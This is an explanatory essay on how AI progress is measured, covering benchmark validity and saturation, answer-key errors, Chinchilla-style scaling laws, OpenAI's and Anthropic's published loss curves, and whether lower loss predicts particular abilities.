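Lewis allows that AI measurement could improve. Early thermometers had similar faults. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so their scales did not match. Physicists eventually developed a real temperature scale by refining theory and instruments together. AI researchers might do the same, though they have nothing like the freezing and boiling points of water to calibrate against.

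### How benchmark papers justify their tests

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully researchers choose and defend their questions. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search. They then used a language model to screen out papers that did not test what language models can do, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

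The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its authors claimed. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer is scored as correct only if it exactly matches the answer key.

Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed on.

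Fewer than 10% of papers used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a request in plain English. Invented tasks appeared in 40.7%. One benchmark, for instance, tests "theory of mind" by having models read fictional conversations and answer questions about what the participants believe. Invented tasks can be good tests, but benchmark designers need some other way to connect the scores to real situations. Only 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

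The findings on statistics affect even the most modest inference from a score. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions. Most of the others lacked the random draw on which Miller's standard errors depend. Only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That much disagreement could noticeably change a figure like 47.8%, but it is unlikely to turn 16.0% into a majority. The review also counts every paper once, regardless of how many major developers report results on its benchmark. It leaves out companies' private tests and everything published after 2024. Its findings also partly reflect how well the papers describe their benchmarks,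 and a benchmark can be better than its description.

Readers also can't tell from a benchmark's poor design whether a particular model's score is too high or too low. A strict answer format lowers the score of a model that reasons well but formats its answers badly. Questions reused from a well-known exam raise the score of a model that has memorised them. A benchmark can have both faults, and both or neither might affect a particular model. To find out, someone has to change the test and see how that model's score changes, or watch the model do the work the test is meant to represent.

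*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) is a broader review of about 100 studies critical of benchmarks. Besides construct validity, it covers misaligned incentives, gaming of results, and tests that ignore how models interact with people and other systems. Because the review collects criticism, it is better evidence of the range of possible faults than of how common they are.

### Errors in the questions themselves

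Bean's team assessed papers. Other researchers have gone through the questions and found that some answers in the key are wrong, which is a more basic fault.

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 of its questions and found 63 wrong answers in the key, or about 1.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between a model at 60% and one at 75%, but they matter a lot near the top of the scale. Even if the rest of the key is right, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 98.8%, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the key's errors.

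Coding benchmarks can be much worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding test, are broken. If all of these rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, whereas if they accepted incorrect ones, scores would be too high. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in how people read this benchmark, but the estimate comes from a detailed audit that used both human annotators and AI agents.

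Checking every question by hand is slow, so researchers at the Stanford AI Lab use patterns in models' answers to flag questions that may be flawed. For instance, a question that strong models miss and weak models get right may have a wrong answer in its key. A language model checks the flagged questions before human experts review them. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the top-ranked flagged questions were flawed.

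Epoch AI has begun to audit benchmarks systematically. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) announced its Benchmark Reviews in October 2026 as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The reviews grade each benchmark as verified, flawed, or not enough information. The last grade keeps readers from assuming that an unexamined test is sound. Epoch also builds benchmarks, so it competes in the field it is judging. A "verified" grade applies only to the test itself, so a developer could still run a verified test with an unusual harness or train a model on its questions.

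### Why benchmarks stop separating models

A benchmark with a sound answer key and a clear definition of what it measures can still become useless for comparing models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They took most from developers' reports and highly cited papers, and added others to cover features such as multilingual questions.

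They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. For example, models that all score around 30% have not mastered the benchmark, and a better method might separate their scores again.

To measure this, they divide the gap between the best model's score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, by its standard error to get *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE. They define the saturation index as exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those had very high saturation (0.9 or more).

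The count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. By the usual formula, the standard error of the gap is about 0.4 points, so the lead is five standard errors and the index is practically zero. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. That leaves 100 effective questions and a standard error of about 4 points, which raises the index to 0.78, or high saturation.

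When they recalculated the index with the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Using the full number can only lower the index, so "nearly half" is at the high end of what the data support. The index, like the scores it is based on, is more reliable for ranking than for measuring amounts.

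The formula also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, even if that score is low. It therefore measures how tightly the top models cluster, and some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated.

The researchers then asked which features of a benchmark delay saturation.

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | 8 private, 52 public | No meaningful difference |
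| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 closed (such as multiple choice) | No meaningful difference |
| Questions not built from templates | 46 without templates, 14 with | No significant difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Questions chosen or written by experts | 24 expert-curated, 36 others | Less saturated at comparable ages |
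| More questions | All 60 | Less saturated |

The last result follows partly from the formula for the index, which includes the number of questions. The result for expert-curated benchmarks is more informative, although the groups of benchmarks differ in age and Akhtar and colleagues don't treat it as proof of causation. Chollet's ARC puzzles were among the expert-curated benchmarks that still separated the leading models after years of use.

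The finding on secret questions is weak evidence because only eight benchmarks were private, and a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample. The finding also concerns only how long a test keeps separating models. Secrecy is also meant to ensure that high scores don't come from memorised answers, and a private test can still do that after it is saturated.

Older benchmarks were saturated more often, but the trend was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. When the researchers analysed all the features together, however, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. They suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for any test that stays the same, but they can't establish this from their data.

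Saturation may also be good news, because if a test is valid and the top models all score near its ceiling, they have mastered the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid but does weaken any inference from small gaps between scores. The saturation index doesn't measure construct validity, so it can't show whether a saturated benchmark records a real achievement.

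### Separating ability from size

Most of these reviews look at one benchmark at a time. With scores from many models on many benchmarks, researchers can also test convergent and discriminant validity directly, by checking which scores rise and fall together. This is difficult because nearly all scores rise together as models get larger.

A school has the same problem if it tests pupils aged 6 to 16. Arithmetic and spelling marks will correlate strongly with each other, and both will correlate with long-jump distances, because older children generally do better at all three. Someone who ignored age might mistake these correlations for evidence of a single general ability.

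*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) finds that two existing approaches mistake other things for ability. Latent factor models, which psychologists developed to study human abilities, explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. They don't account for model size, so the main "ability" they find in language models mostly reflects size. Observational scaling laws, which come from computer science, compress benchmark scores into a few numbers and use these to predict performance on other tasks. They ignore measurement error, so they treat chance features of the particular benchmarks as abilities.

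Measurement error can be considerable. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA Diamond, a version of the science test GPQA, under different settings and got scores from 74% to 80%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. If researchers use a method that doesn't allow for error, they have to treat those six points as a difference in ability.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches by assuming that a model's size affects its abilities, and that those abilities, plus error, produce its scores. In the school example, this means assuming that age improves both arithmetic and spelling, then checking whether pupils who are good at arithmetic *for their age* are also good at spelling for their age. This separates the effect of size from the abilities themselves.

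Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of language model scores. The new model did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and it no longer had the dominant factor that had stood in for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than observational scaling laws did. This second result is the better evidence, because a method fitted only to the quirks of the original benchmarks would do badly on new ones.

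This finding matters for claims that larger models are more capable. If every score rises with model size, gains on ten benchmarks may be one piece of evidence repeated ten times, and they are weak support for ten separate abilities. The method is hard to apply to the leading commercial models because it requires each model's size, which developers mostly keep private. Predicting scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting is a harder check than a single score provides, but showing that an ability is useful to an accounting firm or a hospital takes evidence from outside benchmarks.

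## Training records: compute, scaling laws and prediction loss

Developers record how many parameters a model has, how much text it trained on, how many operations the training took, and how well the trained model predicts text (its loss). These numbers don't depend on an answer key or a definition of reasoning, so they avoid many of the faults that reviewers find in benchmarks. But the first three only measure what went into making the model. Loss measures something the finished model can do, though on a scale that few people find intuitive.

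### What a loss figure means

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, parts of words or, in code, symbols and fragments of names. To compute loss, a tester runs the model over a text it has not seen and looks up the probability it gave, at each position, to the token that actually came next. In an example from Raschka, the tester supplies "I really like" and looks up the probability of "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

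L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers themselves, so the formula can be turned around:

e^(−L) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a mean of about 14%, a loss of 1 to about 37%, and a loss of 0.69 to 50%.

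These percentages are not the share of tokens that the model guesses correctly. Suppose one model gives the right token a 40% probability at each of four positions, but gives a wrong token 50% each time. Its best guess is always wrong, and its average loss is 0.92 nats. Another model gives the right token 90% at three positions and 1% at the fourth. Its best guess is right three times out of four, but its average loss is 1.23 nats because its one confident mistake has a loss of 4.6 nats. Lower loss therefore means better-judged probabilities on average, and usually but not always more correct guesses.

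Small differences in loss also compound over a passage. If model B's loss per token is 0.1 lower than model A's, B gives an average 100-token passage about 22,000 (e^10) times as much probability as A does. Neither the difference in loss nor the ratio of probabilities measures what B can do for a user.

### The scaling law of 2022

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or training compute. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

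L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because writers often could have continued a sentence in several ways. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. With the published constants, the law is:

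L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make each prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. That comes to 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

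Raising both the parameters and the tokens tenfold would take 100 times as many operations. The table compares the result with Chinchilla, the formula's floor, and Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Predicted loss | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 13.6% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
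| Chinchilla with ten times as much of both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| Floor | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 18.5% |

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.12, which cuts the portion above the floor about in half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would again remove about half of what was left, but that would be only 0.06. Equal reductions in loss thus require ever larger multiplications of compute. The formula doesn't show whether the accompanying gains in ability also get smaller.

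The hundredfold example also stretches the formula far beyond the models behind it, the largest of which had 16 billion parameters. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, and that the stated confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Their own fit was:

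L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the same tenfold increases lower the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89, a fall of 0.09 instead of 0.12. The new floor of 1.8172 is slightly higher than the loss the original formula predicts for the larger model. Returns diminish in both versions, but the two give different estimates of how much further the loss can fall, which matters when planning a very large training run.

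Each set of constants applies only to one kind of text, one way of splitting it into tokens and the training methods of the time. A developer with better methods would have to fit a new curve.

### Compute is an input

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher shows why model size is a poor measure of progress. Gopher had four times as many parameters and took nearly as many operations to train, but it was trained on much less text. It scored 60% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, while Chinchilla scored 67.5%.

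Counting training operations is better than counting parameters because it also reflects the amount of training data, but it still measures only the resources a developer used. A training run that fails because of a software fault may take as many operations as one that succeeds. More compute is evidence of a better model only if the developer used it about as well as others did, and developers differ widely in how well they use compute.

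Algorithmic efficiency is how well developers use compute. It doubles when a new method reaches the same result with half the operations. Improvements come from better network designs, better-chosen data, and better ways of adjusting the parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) made an early estimate of these gains using loss on two standard collections of text. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months.

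*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) used a scale of general capability built from many benchmarks instead of loss, and estimated that efficiency grew about sixfold a year. At that rate, better methods have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute after about two and a half years, compared with about four and a half at the older rate. The two estimates cover different periods and measure different results, so they can both be right. Only the newer one includes gains from reinforcement learning. It also includes anything else that raises scores with little compute, such as training on material that closely resembles the tests.

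The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the shortest time, shows how training efficiency improves. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists earlier records that fell from 214.2 seconds to 39.9, mostly through improvements of a few percent or less. For instance, removing one layer of the network saved 0.5%, and upgrading a software library saved 2.4%. Together these steps made training 5.4 times as fast. Brunborg's own entry then reduced the record to 6.7 seconds, making training about 6 times as fast again.

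Brunborg's method gives the model hints from n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens). Looking up what tends to follow a familiar phrase directly helps the model predict the next token, so a sixfold gain in reaching a given loss is not necessarily a sixfold gain in reaching a given ability. The gain might also be smaller in a far bigger model, which can memorise many common phrases without help. The contest also measures time rather than operations, so it rewards software that keeps the chips busier even if the model learns no more from each operation.

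The leading developers' own training runs support the outside estimates. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, less than 170 times what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated the company's training compute. If they did so more for recent models than for older ones, they also underestimated how quickly Anthropic's efficiency improved.

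Both regulators and forecasters use these totals. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such a threshold is simple to state and difficult to dispute, but as methods improve, increasingly capable models can be trained with less compute than it specifies.

Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding a better training method takes many experiments, and the compute they use isn't included in the total for the final model. A developer with more chips can try more ideas, so some apparent algorithmic progress also depends on spending.

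### OpenAI's loss figures

Compute measures what goes into training a model, but a regulator or rival may prefer to measure the result. That is part of the reasoning behind the proposal Pachocki made on November 22, 2026. As Kaplan describes it, every developer would accept the same limits, which would depend on loss along with other measures. None would train a model past a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a supporter at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, who considered loss a much better basis for this than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

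Pachocki supported the proposal with numbers that developers had rarely shared. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It measured base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. These losses mean that the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.7, which correspond to about 50%.

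These losses are much lower than the 1.94 predicted for Chinchilla, but the figures can't be meaningfully compared, because code is more repetitive than ordinary prose and the two companies split text into tokens differently. Differences in loss are informative only between models tested on the same text.

Two days later, Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded an unreleased internal model that OpenAI might never sell.

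A further fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but five to six months at the new one.

### How solid the acceleration is

The existence of a bend in the trend is more certain than the ratio between the later and earlier rates. METR now puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. A wide range is unsurprising when the earlier rate is close to zero. If the later rate stays at 0.156, raising the earlier one from 0.016 to 0.039 lowers the ratio from about ten to four. The yearly fall since February is therefore a better number to quote than the ratio.

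A straight line also describes the earlier period only roughly. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by 0.07 or 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and February 2026, about as much as it actually fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The loss then stayed roughly flat until GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, whose loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. The chart doesn't give the compute behind either model, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 reached that loss with less compute.

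Part of the plateau could come from a change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same text needs fewer of them. Suppose a model's total loss on a short function is 30 nats. If the function has 40 tokens, the average loss is 0.75 nats per token. If a new tokenizer splits it into 36, the average rises to 0.83, although the model predicts the whole function equally well.

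If OpenAI did not correct for the change in tokenizer, the models from GPT-4o onward look worse than they should next to GPT-4. This would hide real progress in 2023 and 2024 and make the later acceleration look too large by comparison. The change could not explain a fall in loss between two models that share a tokenizer. OpenAI could remove the doubt by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

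OpenAI also acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small. Since every model predicts the same text, some of the chance variation cancels out in comparisons. But files from one codebase resemble one another, so if newer models happen to be better at the programming style of a few projects, the whole curve shifts. A second set of files would reveal this shift, but measuring more models on the same files would not.

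A model's loss on OpenAI's code, however large the sample, measures only how well it predicts code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma because researchers commonly reported loss on a single body of text and assumed that it carried over to others. Paloma separately measures how well a model predicts each of 546 kinds of English text and code, including individual Reddit forums and programming languages. A model's predictions can improve on average while getting worse for some of these.

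The choice of code is a particular concern for 2026, when developers were competing to build coding agents. Raschka lists deciding how much code to include in the training data among the unglamorous ways to improve pretraining. A larger share of code would lower loss especially on code. Ivanov's similar results across different texts came from open models, so they don't rule out such a change at OpenAI.

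The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts it but considers it possible. An artefact could explain the break only if it affected models before and after it differently, as a new tokenizer or a new mix of training data could. Shifting every model by the same amount would leave the slopes unchanged.

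Another objection accepts the measurements but disputes what they imply about the future. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then finished a model with the internal name Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the obstacles gone and plenty of unused computing capacity, OpenAI could then train several larger models in quick succession. The commenter calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it, but does not claim to know that it is what happened.

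If this explanation is right, the fall since February is real, but forecasters should not extend it for years, because two years of delayed improvements can arrive together only once. Alternatively, research itself may have become faster, perhaps because AI now does much of it. In that case, losses could keep falling this fast or faster. OpenAI's prediction losses alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both would produce a plateau followed by a steep fall.

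Cotra had hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI's example, and Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that, in METR's assessment, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. That pattern is roughly consistent with OpenAI having fallen behind in pretraining and then caught up. But catching up may not fully explain OpenAI's faster decline, since Anthropic's decline also seems to have sped up somewhat. The companies used different texts, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, not the losses themselves.

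We will learn more from the next few models than from fitting the existing ones in another way. The curve should flatten if OpenAI is catching up, as it uses up its delayed improvements and spare capacity, but stay steep if its research has become faster. To tell these apart, outsiders would also need to know how much compute went into each model. If OpenAI achieved a steep curve by multiplying its compute, rather than at constant compute, continuing it would depend on how quickly the company can obtain more chips.

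If better prediction brings more capability, capability scores should have started rising faster at about the same time as the acceleration, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index did. On December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a possible explanation in a preliminary note, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning before an answer. OpenAI may have improved its models' ability to do this during the years when its loss barely moved, which would have kept capability scores rising. This hypothesis fits Kaplan's report that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic raised capability scores while leaving loss almost unchanged.

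## Whether lower loss brings particular abilities

Kaplan supports the point about reinforcement learning by comparing each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay, gives the figures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists its own scores for the same models, with error ranges.

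| Model | Loss | Score, Anthropic's version | Score, Epoch AI (error range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 (no range) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

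Only losses from the same company are comparable. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. Epoch AI's ranges for these models don't overlap, so measurement error is unlikely to explain either gap. The evidence from Claude is a little weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, which falls within the range for 3.6 Sonnet, so 3.6 Sonnet's lead could be noise. The whole range for 3.7 Sonnet is above 130.

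One would expect identical losses if a company pretrained one model and then trained it further in several ways. If OpenAI and Anthropic did that, the comparison resembles an experiment that holds pretraining fixed, and the gains came from later training and from how testers ran the models. For example, Epoch AI let 3.7 Sonnet use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning.

The table also contains some evidence that lower loss brings greater ability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. Both findings fit Kaplan's conclusion, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. This minimum is best read as what a developer could get out of a pretrained model, since careless later training can turn a model that predicts text well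 into a poor product.

Among newer Claude models, a given fall in loss does not always go with the same gain in score. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, and the score rose by 4.8 points. A forecast of the next model's score based only on its loss could therefore be wrong by several points.

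### Loss as a measure of progress

According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki argues for loss because it covers a broad range of abilities in one number and saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks. It can also give early warning of abilities that no test yet covers, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also observes that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

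Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss misses most of what reinforcement learning adds, as well as the benefit of thinking before answering. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its loss.

Kaplan also worries that a developer who had promised to stay above a certain loss could easily make the number look worse. For example, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule and report a higher loss without weakening the finished product. In an extreme case given by Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could still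 be extremely capable. Customers don't pay for low loss, so such changes cost a company very little. To lower its capability score, by contrast, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

These incentives come from using loss as a limit. A company that wants to advertise its progress has the opposite incentive, and could lower its loss by pretraining on text that resembles the test text. Kaplan's remaining objection, about safety policy rather than measurement, is that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe.

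### Predicting performance on a single task

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it could rise smoothly as loss falls even if performance on individual tasks did not. Developers would also like to predict performance on individual tasks, so that they can train a few small models and work out what an expensive large one could do.

Several teams have found grounds for optimism. In their experiments, two models with the same loss tended to do equally well on a downstream task (a task people want done, as opposed to predicting text), even if one model was larger and the other had trained on more text. Gadre and colleagues related the two with this formula:

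y = ε − k × e^(−γx)

Here *x* is the loss on a chosen text, *y* is the error rate on the task, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Suppose three small models have losses of 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 and get 66%, 60% and 50% of the questions wrong. With ε = 0.75, *k* = 3 and γ = 1, the formula fits these results and predicts an error rate of 34% for a larger model with a loss of 2.0.

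*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how many of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had studied followed a curve of this kind. Only 18 (39%) did. As loss fell, performance on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

Lower loss may help on more than 39% of the tasks, because a task counts as unpredictable even if models improve on it suddenly or with a noisy upward trend. The 39% is also a poor estimate for tasks in general, because the 46 tasks were established tests, not a random sample of what people want done. Even a random sample of 46 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 53%.

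The text used to measure loss can change how loss appears to relate to benchmark scores. Lourie and colleagues compared models that Gadre and colleagues had pretrained, some on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, both groups' scores followed the same curve when plotted against loss on C4. When plotted against loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to do much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which group looked better.

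One possible explanation is that a model with little code in its training data predicts code badly even if it is good at other things, so it looks unusually capable for its loss. The same problem could affect anyone who compared models with different training data by their loss on code, the measure OpenAI uses. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference, but he was predicting the ECI, an index in which errors on individual tasks can cancel out.

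Small differences in procedure also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, and found different trends on three. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed a smooth curve in one study and changed direction in the other, which offered fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the shape and noisiness of the trend differed. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the tests and the choice of models, not from the abilities.

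Lourie and colleagues trained no new models, and they acknowledge that the two projects they drew on could share biases they have missed. The models from the Magnusson study had at most one billion parameters, and the analysis covers only pretraining, so it can't show how predictable the abilities of today's leading models are. It does show that developers should check for a smooth curve on each task before relying on one. Lourie and colleagues also think better techniques might solve the problem, as they did for training neural networks, which was once notoriously difficult and is now routine.

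Measuring loss on the task itself seems to help predict scores. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used small models to predict this loss for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then converted it into a predicted score. On four tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the predictions were within 2 points of the actual scores. The average error across all tasks was 4 points, so some of the others were considerably worse. Overall loss can be measured without choosing abilities in advance, but this method works only for an ability that someone has already thought of and written a test for, so it can't give warning of an unexpected one.

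### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had already disagreed about tasks on which performance stays flat and then rises sharply. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities, where models below a certain size did about as well as chance and larger ones did much better. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict them from tests on small models. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of the jumps could disappear under a different scoring rule.

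Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10 tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. A scorer who accepts only perfect answers will mark the model right with probability *p*^10, which is 11% at *p* = 0.80 and 60% at *p* = 0.95. The table adds other values of *p*, the corresponding loss, and an answer of 100 tokens.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | 10-token answer fully right | 100-token answer fully right |
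|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.3% | Almost never |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | Almost never |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 37% |

Between the top two rows, the model gets much better at predicting tokens, but a tester with 100 questions might well record a score of zero both times. The same-sized improvement in *p* from 0.80 to 0.95 looks like a new ability. For the longer answer, the jump comes at a higher *p*. A tester who gave partial credit for each correct token would see steady progress throughout.

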